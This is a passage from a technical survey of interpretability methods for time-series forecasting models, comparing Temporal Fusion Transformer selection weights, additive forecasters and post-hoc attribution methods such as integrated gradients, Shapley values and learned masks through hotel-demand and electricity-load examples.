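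The building's managers could therefore do without solar irradiance, despite its weight. The experiment shows that a selection weight is a poor guide to how much accuracy a covariate adds. As with closures and mobility in the hotel example, it doesn't prove that the weight misdescribes the original network, because past load already reflects much of the weather.

A ranking also leaves out anything the network never received. Nicola and colleagues had not included public holidays as an input, and the forecasts were worse than the yearly average on 32 of 52 holidays. When they added a holiday flag, the number fell to 15.

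### What a weight leaves out

The importance table would be a table of shares if the forecast were a sum of the covariates times their weights. But each weight multiplies a transformed embedding, whose size and sign are free. Suppose the hotel's network has two inputs and embeddings of only two numbers:

| Input | Selection weight | Transformed embedding | Weight × embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure index | 0.7 | (0.1, −0.1) | (0.07, −0.07) |
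| Cut in mobility | 0.3 | (2, −1) | (0.6, −0.3) |

Suppose the rest of the network changes the forecast by −10 × the first number + 5 × the second. Closures then lower the forecast by about 1 room (−0.7 − 0.35) and mobility lowers it by 7.5 (−6 − 1.5), but the importance table would still rank closures first, at 70%. If mobility's embedding were (−2, 1), its weight would still be 0.3, but it would add 7.5 rooms. The weight shows neither the size nor the direction of a covariate's contribution.

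Embeddings can differ in scale even though each GRN ends with LayerNorm, because LayerNorm applies learned gains, different for each input, after rescaling. Both vectors in the example are (1, −1) after rescaling. Gains of (0.1, 0.1) produce the first, and gains of (2, 1) produce the second. LayerNorm's learned shifts can also make an embedding large but nearly constant, so an input could get a high weight even though its value makes almost no difference.

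The layers after the selection step can completely cancel the contribution of a weighted input. If the rest of the network computed 5 × the first number + 10 × the second, mobility's contribution would be 3 − 3 = 0. After the selection step, the real network has a recurrent layer, an attention layer, several gates, and connections that bypass them. Nicola and colleagues found that their network's attention over past hours peaked at 11:00–12:00 regardless of which hour it was forecasting. They suspect that the network distinguishes the forecast hours mainly in later layers.

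The softmax makes the weights sum to 1, so a weight also depends on which other inputs are present, and a single input gets a weight of 1 even if it is useless. Three of Lim and colleagues' four datasets had only one static covariate, and its weight was 1.000 in every forecast. *Spatially-Enhanced Temporal Fusion Transformer* (2025) reports the same for a single known-future input.

Whether a weight is large also depends on the number of inputs. Lim and colleagues highlight weights above 0.1, but an equal split among eight known-future inputs would give each one 0.125. They therefore highlight the day of the month as important even though its median weight, 0.116, is less than an equal share.

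The network splits weight among related inputs. *Efficacy of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Runoff Simulation* (2025) gave it precipitation from three data sources, and the weights ranked Daymet first, then Maurer and NLDAS. A low weight on NLDAS doesn't mean that its precipitation data are poor. *OmniTFT* (2025), a version for intensive-care data, counters this dilution by adding up the weights within groups of inputs.

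We can't compare weights between static, past and known-future inputs, because each group has its own softmax. Future promotions have a weight of 0.170 and past sales 0.324, but the table doesn't show which mattered more to the forecast. Nor can we add the 0.075 for past promotions to the 0.170 for future ones. The importance of static covariates is the hardest to judge, because they also influence the forecast through the four context vectors, one of which helps set the other inputs' weights. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) nevertheless describes the past and future weights as interpretable as feature importance.

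Finally, each weight depends on all the inputs in its group. If closures rise, the network may shift weight from last week's demand to mobility, and the forecast will change even if the weight on closures is tiny. Hard gates had the same problem in the troponin example, but they offered a guarantee that these weights don't, because a softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

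Researchers on language models argued about the same kind of weight before most forecasters began using it. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied networks that classify texts using a softmax-weighted average over the words. They reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should give a different prediction.

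Neither held consistently. On movie reviews, the rank correlation between the weights and a gradient measure (how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in each word) was about 0.37 for a recurrent network and 0.65 for a simpler network that processed each word separately, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Jain and Wallace then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the predicted probability by no more than 0.01, and they often found some. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. They conclude that a heatmap of the original weights would mislead a reader about what was responsible for the prediction.

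Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, reply that Jain and Wallace altered the weights by hand, separately for each text, and never trained a model that computes the alternative weights itself. They also argue that a second explanation does not make the first one false, and that attention scores provide "an explanation; not the explanation".

They also tested what happens when all weights are forced to be equal. The F1 score (1 is perfect) for sorting news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so there was no point in asking what the weights explained there. For detecting diabetes in hospital records, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Next they gave the trained weights to a basic model that treats each word on its own. On the diabetes records, this model scored 0.753, compared with 0.699 when it learned its own weights and 0.404 with equal ones, so the trained weights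 contained information about which words matter.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to imitate the original predictions with different weights. These models classified as well as the originals. Their weights usually guided the basic model less well than the original weights did, scoring 0.503 on diabetes, but did equally well on anemia, a second medical task. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that this should give pause to anyone looking for one faithful interpretation. *There is More to Attention* (2025) attributes a similar middle position to a 2022 paper by Bibal and colleagues.

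The dispute affects the Temporal Fusion Transformer's two kinds of weight differently. Jain and Wallace suspect that recurrent networks did badly because they mix the words before attention weighs them, so the weight on "waste" applies to a vector that may contain information about any word in the review. The transformer's attention over days has the same problem because it comes after the recurrent layer, so a peak at last Saturday need not mean that Saturday's own data mattered. The selection weights come before any mixing, and each multiplies a vector made from one input. This arrangement is closer to that of the simpler network that did better. The selection weights also pass a version of the equal-weights test, because replacing them with fixed weights made the forecasts worse.

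Neither side's experiments used forecasts. On the critics' side, *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful importances for the inputs should prefer attention weights to methods designed to provide them. An analyst can also apply those methods to a Temporal Fusion Transformer. The best answer is probably that reading attention weights takes little computation, which is a weak reason when a wrong ranking would have serious consequences.

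*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) makes the related point that looking at weights without changing anything in the network can't establish what the network uses. *CVTA* (2026), which presents a forecaster for irregularly sampled series, tests its weights by changing them. It sets the weights of the three most attended variables to zero, rescales the rest to sum to 1 and measures the change in error. It repeats this for the three least attended variables and concludes that the weights are faithful. Such a test can show that the top-ranked variables matter more than the bottom-ranked ones, but a network could pass it even if its weights were far from proportional to each variable's share of the forecast.

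## Explaining by addition: forecasts that are sums of covariate contributions

The hotel formula, 50 + 0.5 × last week's demand − 10 × closure index − 0.2 × mobility cut, needs no separate explanation because its forecast is a sum of terms, each a number of rooms added or subtracted. A selection weight doesn't give this information. Additive forecasters keep the sum but replace the fixed weights with neural networks.

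When a forecast is a sum with one term per covariate, listing the terms reproduces the calculation, with no remainder and no extra model runs. Each input also gets the same credit whatever order we reveal the inputs in. For example, revealing closures changes the forecast by the same amount whether or not we already know mobility. Each term minus its average is therefore the input's Shapley value, as in the linear case, provided we replace hidden inputs in the same way. *FreqLens* (2026) relies on the same property of sums, but its terms are frequencies in the series, not covariates.

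Additive forecasts may also be easier for managers to adjust. Feddersen and Cleophas (2024), in *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts*, suggest that managers already think of demand as a baseline plus or minus the effects of known events. A manager who expects an unusually weak promotion could then correct that one term and leave the rest alone. Feddersen and Cleophas add that no study has yet compared how analysts work with additive and black-box forecasts.

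### One small network per covariate

A neural additive model gives each covariate its own small network:

forecast = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_D(x_D)

Each network takes one number and returns one number, so an analyst can plot it as a curve. The curve for closures would show their effect, in rooms, at every level of the index, and it could bend, whereas the hotel formula allows only a straight line.

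*Neural additive time-series models* extends the idea by using a separate network for each covariate at each past time step. With 90 days and three inputs, that requires 270 networks, so the paper also examines versions that share them. *Neural Additive Models for Nowcasting* (2022) uses a similar design. In its test on synthetic data, only the series related to the target made large contributions.

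Kim, Lee and Kim (2024), in *Transparent Networks for Multivariate Time Series*, object that separate networks for separate days cannot capture patterns over time. For example, no such sum can represent a promotion that works only if there was none the day before. One remedy is to give each network a covariate's whole recent history. *Function-Valued Causal Influence in Nonlinear Time Series* (2026) studies forecasters of this form:

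forecast of series j = βⱼ + Σᵢ fᵢⱼ(last K values of series i)

The promotion network can now respond to the sequence of promotions, and its term still depends on nothing else.

### N-BEATSx: covariates times computed coefficients

Olivares, Challu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural basis expansion analysis with exogenous variables*, built N-BEATSx to forecast electricity prices. It consists of blocks, and each block uses a network to compute coefficients θ from the recent past. In the interpretable version, the block then multiplies the coefficients by fixed shapes or by the covariates themselves:

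trend = θ₀ + θ₁t + θ₂t² + …
seasonal part = Σᵢ [θᵢ cos(2πit/N) + θ′ᵢ sin(2πit/N)]
covariate part = Σᵢ θᵢ × (covariate i over the horizon)

Here t runs over the horizon and N sets how fast the waves oscillate. The forecast is the sum of all the blocks' outputs. Each block also reconstructs the part of the past window that it accounts for, and the next block receives only the remainder.

Suppose the government has announced closures for Monday to Wednesday, and the network computes a coefficient of −10 for the closure index. The closure term is then −10 rooms on each of those three days and 0 from Thursday. If the preceding month had been different, the network might have computed a coefficient of −6.

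The interpretable N-BEATSx was about as accurate as a generic version with no fixed shapes. Its mean absolute error was lower in three of five electricity markets and higher in two. Adding covariates had a much larger effect on accuracy. In the German market, the error was 5.31 for the original N-BEATS, which takes no covariates, and 3.29 for the interpretable N-BEATSx.

Feddersen and Cleophas also multiply covariates by computed coefficients, but they add the products to a single demand level that a network projects from past data. Their model had a lower percentage error than the Temporal Fusion Transformer on one of three retail datasets (0.297 against 0.310) and a higher error on the other two (0.202 against 0.191, and 0.414 against 0.407). It trained in roughly half the time or less.

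Multiplying by the covariate is limiting because a covariate of zero always has an effect of zero. In one example, sales stayed high on a day without a promotion that fell between promotion days. The Temporal Fusion Transformer predicted this, but the additive model could not because the promotion flag was 0 that day.

### PatchDecomp: a term for each stretch of each input

PatchDecomp, the network by Tomioka and Yoshimura, cuts every input series into patches and turns each patch into a vector separately from the others. A single attention layer then combines the vectors for each stretch of the future. After that the network uses only linear steps, and applying a linear step to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each part and then adding. With a single attention head, and leaving out the final return to the original scale, the forecast is:

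forecast = Σⱼ L(aⱼvⱼ + bⱼzⱼ)

zⱼ is the vector for patch j, vⱼ is a transformed copy of it, aⱼ is its attention weight, bⱼ is a learned bias and L is the final linear map. Each summand is one patch's contribution, and a covariate's contribution is the sum of its patches' contributions.

Tomioka and Yoshimura tested the network with covariates by forecasting the next 24 hours of electricity prices in five markets from the previous 168 hours. Each market has two covariates of its own, such as forecasts of load and wind generation, to which they added the month, day of the week and hour. They used one-day patches, tuned every forecaster on validation data and trained each with five random seeds. The table shows mean absolute errors.

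| Market | PatchDecomp | N-BEATSx | Temporal Fusion Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nord Pool | 2.26 | 2.27 | 2.11 |
| PJM (United States) | 3.23 | 3.42 | 3.40 |
| Belgium | 5.36 | 5.54 | 5.37 |
| France | 4.70 | 4.72 | 4.59 |
| Germany | 4.96 | 4.80 | 4.58 |

Of the five forecasters compared, PatchDecomp had the lowest error in two markets and the Temporal Fusion Transformer in three. The additive form therefore lost little accuracy here. All five received the covariates, so we can't tell from these errors how much the covariates helped. We also can't compare the errors with the 3.29 that Olivares and colleagues report for Germany, because they retrained every day, averaged four models and used a longer test period.

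In the Belgian example, the largest contributions plausibly came from the last day of prices and from the next day's load and generation. PatchDecomp's rankings also did better than the Temporal Fusion Transformer's weights in tests that delete the top-ranked inputs.

### Which covariates receive a term

A covariate can influence an additive forecast without having a term in the sum.

| Design | Static | Past-only | Known-future |
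|---|---|---|---|
| One network per covariate and time step | No separate input | Own terms | Not accepted |
| N-BEATSx, interpretable version | Input, to share information between similar series | No term, as it has no future values to multiply | Own term |
| Model by Feddersen and Cleophas | Input only | Input only | Own term, if the user asks for one |
| PatchDecomp | Input only | Own terms | Own terms |

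PatchDecomp explains static covariates worst because it adds their information to every patch's vector. A hotel's location could therefore change all the contributions without receiving one itself, and a hotel chain would need another method to measure how much location matters. Tomioka and Yoshimura leave this problem for future work.

### Interactions need terms of their own

A plain sum can't forecast whether the two coin flips match. If a match counts as 1 and a mismatch as 0, a sum f(first flip) + g(second flip) would need f(heads) + g(heads) = 1 and f(tails) + g(tails) = 1, so the four values would add up to 2. But it would also need f(heads) + g(tails) = 0 and f(tails) + g(heads) = 0, so the same four values would add up to 0. The best such sum forecasts ½ every time.

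Forecasts that use real covariates have a milder version of this problem. Kim and colleagues compared their additive network with 15 other models on eight datasets. It had the best average rank, but black-box models did best on four datasets, which Kim and colleagues attribute to interactions between inputs. On air quality, a transformer explained 71% of the variance, their network 58%, and the design with one network per covariate and time step 55%. On a small energy dataset, their network explained 49% and the transformer 26%, probably because the transformer overfitted.

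A designer can add a term for each pair of covariates. Twenty covariates have 190 pairs, and Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) note in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* that modellers usually stop at pairs because the number of possible terms grows exponentially. Pair terms also create an ambiguity, since a term for closures and mobility together can absorb the effect of closures alone. Modellers usually fix this by requiring each term to average zero over each of its inputs.

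Feddersen and Cleophas instead ask the user to rank the covariates, for example as weekday, price, promotion, holiday. With this ranking, the coefficient for promotions may depend on the weekday, but the coefficient for the weekday may not depend on promotions. If promotions work better on Saturdays, the extra sales therefore count toward the promotion term. With the opposite ranking they would count toward the weekday term, so the division of credit partly reflects the user's choice.

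*Interpretable Spatial-Temporal Forecasting via Additive Neural Decomposition and Knowledge Distillation* (Lee and Kim, 2026) describes a traffic forecaster with one shared term for interactions. On one benchmark, the forecaster's error was 1.62, compared with 1.69 for the best black-box model. On another, the faithfulness score of its components was only 0.53, but training it to imitate a black-box forecaster raised the score to 0.92. The forecast was a strict sum before and after this training, so additive form alone did not make the components faithful.

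### Terms that depend on other inputs

In the design with one network per covariate, a term changes only when its own covariate does. In N-BEATSx and PatchDecomp, a term can also change when other inputs do. N-BEATSx computes the closure coefficient from past demand, and Olivares and colleagues used their tuning procedure to choose whether the covariates also enter that calculation. In PatchDecomp, the attention weights sum to 1 across all patches, so changing one patch changes the weights of the others.

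Suppose a network of this kind forecasts hotel demand from two patches, one of past demand and one of closures:

| | Weight × value, demand | Weight × value, closures | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0.6 × 120 = 72 | 0.4 × (−20) = −8 | 64 |
| Open | 0.8 × 120 = 96 | 0.2 × 0 = 0 | 96 |

On a closed day, the explanation attributes −8 rooms to closures, and the terms add up exactly. But switching the index to open raises this model's forecast by 32 rooms, 24 of them through the demand term. A manager who took the −8 for the model's response to closures would underestimate it by a factor of four. The sum accurately records the last step of the calculation, but not how the network computed the weights. Tomioka and Yoshimura are right that their terms are more informative than attention weights, but the terms don't completely separate the covariates.

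### Many sums, one forecast

Strictly separate terms have a different weakness. Because closures and mobility always moved together in the hotel's training data, we can add any multiple of (40 × closure index − mobility cut) to the formula without changing a single forecast on those data. Besides the closures-only and mobility-only versions, this gives, for example,

50 + 0.5 × last week's demand − 40 × closure index + 0.55 × mobility cut

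With today's inputs this is 50 + 40 − 40 + 22 = 72, as before. From its terms, the manager would conclude that closures lowered the forecast by 40 rooms and that people staying at home raised it by 22.

Statisticians call the general problem concurvity, meaning that some function of one covariate nearly equals a sum of functions of the others. Flexible networks make it worse because they can produce more such functions. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) shows it in *NeuralProphet* (2021), an additive forecaster with terms for trend, seasons, events and known-future covariates. When the researchers gave its daily and weekly patterns 400 waves each, the weekly pattern could also contain daily waves, and the two patterns developed large swings that cancelled each other out.

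Their remedy adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ × average over all pairs of terms of |correlation between the two terms|

They trained 60 networks with the penalty and 60 without it on Californian house prices, from different random starting weights. The penalty made input importance more consistent from run to run, but it raised the error from about 0.58 to 0.64.

Zhang and colleagues doubt that this penalty solves the problem. Like the selection penalties, it chooses arbitrarily between identical covariates. They also found that weakly correlated terms can still depend on each other nonlinearly. In a simulation where three inputs directly drove the target, replacing one of them with an indirect cause raised the error only from 0.528 to 0.539. They recommend giving experts several good models to compare.

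Another option is to adopt a rule that picks one sum. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) lists several, including one that requires the terms to be uncorrelated, in a specific sense, under the joint distribution of the inputs. Such a rule makes the terms reproducible, but a different rule would divide the credit differently, and we could not tell from the forecasts which was right.

### Long sums and a shorter alternative

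An exact sum can also have too many terms to read. Tomioka and Yoshimura's formula gives 47 patches for the electricity test: seven past days for each of six series, plus the next day for each of the five covariates. Each patch contributes to each of the 24 forecast hours, so one day's forecast has 1,128 contributions. They shorten the list by summing each patch's absolute contributions, which discards the signs.

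Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *ProtoTS*, start from the other end, with a few typical curves that the network learns, called prototypes. ProtoTS takes in past values of the target and past and future values of the covariates, and deliberately mixes them into one vector z. Each prototype i has a position μᵢ and a curve pᵢ:

wᵢ = exp(−distance from z to μᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−distance from z to μⱼ)
forecast = Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ

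For the hotel, the prototypes might be an ordinary week, a week of closures and a holiday week, with 95, 60 and 110 rooms on Saturday. Weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give a forecast of 9.5 + 48 + 11 = 68.5 rooms. The user can also split a prototype into more specific ones. When Peng and colleagues split a Spring Festival prototype for an electricity dataset, the squared error for that period fell from 0.099 to 0.090.

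Mixing covariates seems to improve accuracy. On synthetic electricity-load data with 22 covariates, ProtoTS had a mean absolute error of 0.106, compared with 0.134 for the next best forecaster, 0.213 for the Temporal Fusion Transformer and 0.563 for N-BEATSx.

Peng and colleagues also showed 24 people forecasts with explanations and asked them about the inputs, such as which season the day belonged to. People answered 77% of the questions correctly with ProtoTS, 64% with the Temporal Fusion Transformer and 62% with N-BEATSx. The example question suits ProtoTS, since some of its curves correspond to seasons. A hotel manager could not learn from ProtoTS how many rooms the closures took off the forecast, because closures affect it only by moving z closer to one curve or another.

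## Explaining afterwards: attributing a trained forecaster's output

A hotel chain that keeps its existing forecaster needs a post-hoc method, which explains a model that has already been trained. Most of these methods, like Kechyn's, rerun the model on altered inputs. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) required *TimeSHAP* to work this way because at Feedzai, a company that detects bank fraud, they may have access to a model only through an interface that returns its predictions.

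Post-hoc methods also let an analyst compare models. Methods that alter the inputs give the same kind of score for any forecaster, so the analyst can check whether two very different models use the holiday flag in the same way.

The main drawback of these methods is that most come from work on classifiers. *WinTSR* (Islam and Fox, 2025) lists ten earlier methods for explaining time-series predictions. All ten had been tested on classification, but only two had also been tested on regression, the prediction of numbers. A classifier usually returns one score to explain, whereas a forecaster returns a number for every step of the horizon and may take covariates that extend into the future.

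To compare the methods, we'll use a hotel forecaster whose covariates interact:

demand = 90 − 10 × closure index − 0.2 × mobility cut − 0.1 × closure index × mobility cut

The reference values are zero, meaning no closures and no cut in mobility. Full closure lowers the forecast by 10, a 40% cut in mobility lowers it by 8, and both together lower it by a further 4. The forecast is therefore 68, and the methods have to divide the difference of −22 from the reference forecast between the two inputs.

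### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest attribution is the size of the gradient, the output's response to a small change in one input:

importance of input i = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

At today's inputs, the gradient is −14 rooms per unit of the closure index and −0.3 rooms per percentage point of mobility. The second number is small only because of its units. Multiplying each gradient by the input's distance from its reference value gives −14 and −12 rooms. These add up to −26, which overstates the drop by 4 rooms.

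Gradients also describe only how the forecast responds to small changes in the current inputs. If forecast demand fell steeply as the closure index rose to 0.5 and then levelled off, the gradient at full closure would be zero, even though closures had lowered the forecast.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, fix both problems. They move all inputs together in a straight line from the reference values b to today's values x and average the gradient along the way:

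share of input i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

In the example, the gradient for closures goes from −10 at the start of the line to −14 at the end, so its average is −12. The gradient for mobility goes from −0.2 to −0.3, an average of −0.25, and 40 × −0.25 = −10. The shares are −12 and −10, which add up to the total change in the forecast, −22, as shares always do with this method.

Integrated gradients needs access to the network's gradients, so it can't explain a forecaster available only through a prediction interface or one made of decision trees. The line from the baseline to the actual input also passes through values that never occurred in training, such as 0.5 for a yes/no promotion flag. The method can also be slow. In *NVExplain* (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, 2026), it took between 52 and 259 seconds, depending on the dataset, to explain 72-step forecasts by the foundation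 model MOMENT, probably because each forecast step needs its own gradients.

### Occlusion

Occlusion replaces one input, runs the forecaster again and takes the difference:

share of input i = f(all inputs) − f(all inputs, with i replaced)

Without closures the forecast would be 82, so closures get −14. Without mobility it would be 80, so mobility gets −12. Each attribution includes the whole interaction, and they again sum to −26.

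Occlusion makes the opposite mistake when one input can stand in for another. Suppose the forecaster were 90 − 22 × (the larger of the closure index and mobility cut/40). The forecast is still 68. Replacing either covariate alone changes nothing, because the other keeps the larger value at 1. Both covariates therefore get an attribution of zero, although replacing both raises the forecast by 22.

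Methods in this family differ mainly in what they replace an input with. *What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni et al., 2020) compared using random numbers with using values the same input takes elsewhere in the data. The choice can change the result a great deal. The Morris index, used in work on pandemic forecasters, averages the effects of changing one input at a time from many starting points.

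Islam and Fox's own method combines two occlusions. It hides everything at one time step and measures the change in output, then hides a single input at that step and measures the change again. The score is the product of the two changes, with the first rescaled across time steps. This favours inputs at influential time steps, but the score is no longer in rooms. Because the method uses absolute changes, the score also doesn't show whether an input raised or lowered the forecast.

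### Shapley values

Shapley values also rely on replacing inputs, but they average over every combination of the others:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, or "players", S runs over every group (coalition) of players without i, and v(S) is the forecast when only S is revealed. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two players there are two orderings:

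| Order | Closures | Mobility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closures revealed first | −10 | −12 | −22 |
| Mobility revealed first | −14 | −8 | −22 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −12 | −10 | −22 |

The interaction of −4 goes to whichever covariate comes second, so each gets half of it on average. In the forecaster where one covariate can substitute for the other, each would get −11 instead of zero.

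The equal split is a convention. Integrated gradients also split the interaction equally here, but they would not if it were −0.0025 × closure index × mobility cut². That interaction also equals −4 today, so the Shapley values, which depend only on the four forecasts, would still be −12 and −10. Integrated gradients would give about −11.3 and −10.7. The methods would differ only in how they divide the interaction, an effect that neither covariate has alone.

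The bigger problem is the amount of computation. With n players there are 2ⁿ coalitions, and Kechyn's sales network has 180 input values. KernelSHAP, the most common shortcut, samples coalitions and fits a linear model to the forecasts, with one weight per player. Bento and colleagues give the importance of a coalition of size s among m players in that fit:

(m − 1) / [(number of coalitions of size s) × s × (m − s)]

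With seven players, a coalition of one or six has a weight of 1/7, and a coalition of three or four has a weight of 1/70. The fit therefore depends most on coalitions that are almost empty or almost full. With these weights, the fitted numbers approximate the Shapley values.

### Who the players are

Sampling alone is not enough for long windows, so designers also reduce the number of players. In TimeSHAP, a player can be one input over the entire window, all inputs at one time step, or a single cell (one input at one time step). TimeSHAP replaces the values of hidden players with their averages from the training data.

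TimeSHAP saves computation by merging old events. It splits the history into an older and a recent part, treats them as two players, and moves the split until the older part's Shapley value falls below a tolerance. It then treats everything before the split as one player. To score cells, each of which is one input at one time step, it first finds the most important inputs and the most important time steps, then computes individual values only for the cells where they intersect.

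Bento and colleagues applied this to a classifier of bank-account takeovers. For the sequences it flagged as fraud, the latest event contributed 41% of the score on average, and merging left only 10% of the original length. The client's age also received notably high credit in the explanations. A later audit confirmed that the classifier had a higher false-positive rate for older clients, so a real fault in a deployed model was found through post-hoc explanation.

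Merging old events will help less with forecasts, which often depend on last month's or last year's pattern. WindowSHAP (Nayebi and colleagues, 2023), designed for classifiers, instead groups neighbouring time steps across the whole input. Cutting 90 days into nine windows reduces 2⁹⁰ coalitions to 512, but all the days in a window then share one attribution. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) treats each group of related variables over a stretch of time as one player. If closures and mobility were in one group, the pair would get −22, with no interaction between them to split.

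*TsSHAP* (Raykar, Jati and colleagues, 2023) was designed for forecasting. It collects the forecasts the model makes at successive cutoffs in the historical data, then trains a second model, made of decision trees, to approximate them from inputs that people can understand, such as last week's value, a rolling average, the month, a holiday flag or an outside series like discounts. TreeSHAP, which is fast for tree models, then computes Shapley values for the second model. The user can get explanations for one forecast date, a period such as the next four weeks, or the forecaster as a whole.

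TsSHAP's attributions describe the imitation, so they explain the forecaster only as well as the two models match. They can be wrong even when the match on past data is close. In the first hotel example, closures and mobility always moved together, so an imitation of the closures-only forecaster could rely entirely on mobility and still match every past forecast. TsSHAP would then credit a covariate that the forecaster never uses.

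### Comparing foundation models

*Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) avoids both sampling and imitation. Many foundation models accept a history of any length and any set of covariates, so the method can leave out a hidden input. It treats four blocks of past electricity load and three covariates as the seven players, which makes 2⁷ = 128 coalitions, few enough to compute exact Shapley values. When all seven are hidden, it uses the average load over roughly the past year as the forecast.

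They explained a year of day-ahead forecasts for a German grid operator from two very different models. Chronos-2 was trained on time series, while TabPFN-TS adapts a model for ordinary data tables. The table shows each player's share of the total absolute Shapley values.

| Player | Chronos-2 | TabPFN-TS |
|---|---|---|
| Load more than four weeks ago | 23.6% | 29.2% |
| Load two to four weeks ago | 23.4% | 18.7% |
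| Load two to seven days ago | 19.9% | 18.6% |
| Load on the last day | 22.3% | 20.6% |
| Sunday or holiday flag | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| Temperature | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| Solar irradiance | 2.7% | 2.7% |

The two models rank the covariates in the same order but use the flag differently, which is not visible from the accuracy figures alone. TabPFN-TS relies on the flag to predict lower load on Sundays and higher load on Mondays. Chronos-2 gets the weekly pattern from past load and uses the flag mainly for public holidays.

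Explaining a single day's forecast can help diagnose errors. On 7 January, the first working day after the Christmas holidays, Chronos-2 forecast too little load. The flag raised the forecast, as it should, but the previous day's low load reduced it.

The covariates' small shares understate how much they improve accuracy. Together they get 11% of the credit in Chronos-2 and 13% in TabPFN-TS, yet including them cut the average error by 27.0% and 31.5%, respectively. This is probably because contributions are measured against a flat yearly average, so the ordinary daily rise and fall of demand counts as a large contribution. Past load provides most of it, while the covariates make smaller adjustments.

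Computing one explanation took 5 seconds for Chronos-2 and about 6 minutes for TabPFN-TS. *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) has since extended the method to two more foundation models, TiRex-2 and TimesFM-3.

### Learned masks

Shapley methods run the forecaster on many combinations of inputs, whereas mask methods search for one good combination. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, give every input at every time step a number m between 0 and 1. Their method, Dynamask, can replace values with the average of the same series at nearby times:

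masked value = m × actual value + (1 − m) × nearby average

If a hotel sold 60 rooms on a day when the nearby average was 80, m = 0.25 turns the 60 into 75. Later values are unknown in forecasting, so another version averages only past and present values.

Dynamask finds the mask by gradient descent, minimizing

Σ (forecast from masked inputs − original forecast)² + λₐ ‖sorted mask − rₐ‖² + λ_c Σ |mₜ₊₁ − mₜ|

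The first term keeps the forecast close to the original. In the second, rₐ is a list of zeros followed by ones, where a is the share of ones, so the mask tends to keep that share of the inputs and discard the rest. The optional third term penalizes jumps in the mask from one time step to the next. The user can fit masks for several values of a and choose the smallest a that keeps the forecast within a set tolerance.

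Crabbé and van der Schaar tested Dynamask on a simulated classification task in which exactly one of three inputs mattered at each moment. Dynamask marked 32% of the cells as important, close to the true third, while integrated gradients marked 87%. They also tested it on a simple formula with numeric output, where all methods had a precision of at least 0.99, but Dynamask's recall score was 0.58 or 0.68 and the others' was 0.14 to 0.16. The recall score averages over cut-offs, so it also penalizes a method that ranks the inputs correctly but gives most of them small values.

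A mask value has no sign and is not a share of the forecast, and one mask covers the whole horizon. Dynamask also can't detect the influence of covariates that don't change during the window. If the closure index was 1 throughout, its nearby average is also 1, so masking it changes nothing, and Dynamask will rate closures as unimportant however strongly the forecaster responds to them.

Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, objects that nearby averages destroy regular patterns. Replacing a Saturday peak with the average of the surrounding days gives the forecaster a week without a Saturday. The forecast changes, so an ordinary Saturday looks important. His method, ExtremalMask, trains a second network, NN, to produce the replacements, which could for example make one Saturday resemble the others. It minimizes

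λ₁‖m‖₁ + λ₂‖NN(x)‖₁ + difference between the two predictions

The middle term pulls the replacements towards zero. Without it, the second network could copy the input exactly, and the mask would then drop everything without penalty, so nothing would seem important. Enguehard also considered training a network to alter the input freely, without a mask, but rejected this because the network could pack the information into a small part of the input, as with the digit selector's hidden code.

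On the classification task with three inputs, ExtremalMask had a precision score of 0.885 and Dynamask 0.711, with similar recall (0.781 and 0.763). Enguehard suggests using squared error for models that output numbers, but tested only classifiers. *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (2024) argues that learned replacements can still be unlike any real data, and trains them to resemble other real samples.

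*Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) favours both mask methods for predicting organ failure, partly because their attributions vary less from one time step to the next. Such smoothness is weak evidence of faithfulness, since Dynamask's loss can reward it directly.

### Replacements from a generator

Tonekaboni and colleagues use a generator, a model trained to produce realistic values of the inputs, in their method, FIT. It scores how much an observation at time t explains of the latest change in the prediction:

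score of S = KL(p_all ‖ p_before) − KL(p_all ‖ p_before+S)

KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The prediction p_all uses all data up to time t, p_before uses data only up to t − 1, and p_before+S adds only the new values of the inputs in S. FIT computes p_before+S by sampling the other inputs many times from the generator, given the past and S, and averaging the model's predictions.

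Suppose hotel forecasts are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 10 rooms. The KL divergence between two forecasts is then the squared difference in their means divided by 200. Yesterday's forecast had a mean of 90 and today's data lower it to 70, so the first term is 20²/200 = 2. If today's closure index alone would have lowered the mean to 74, the remaining divergence is 4²/200 = 0.08 and closures score 2 − 0.08 = 1.92. If mobility alone would have lowered it to 84, the remaining divergence is 14²/200 = 0.98 and mobility scores 2 − 0.98 = 1.02. The scores add up to 2.94, which is more than 2, because they are not shares of the first term.

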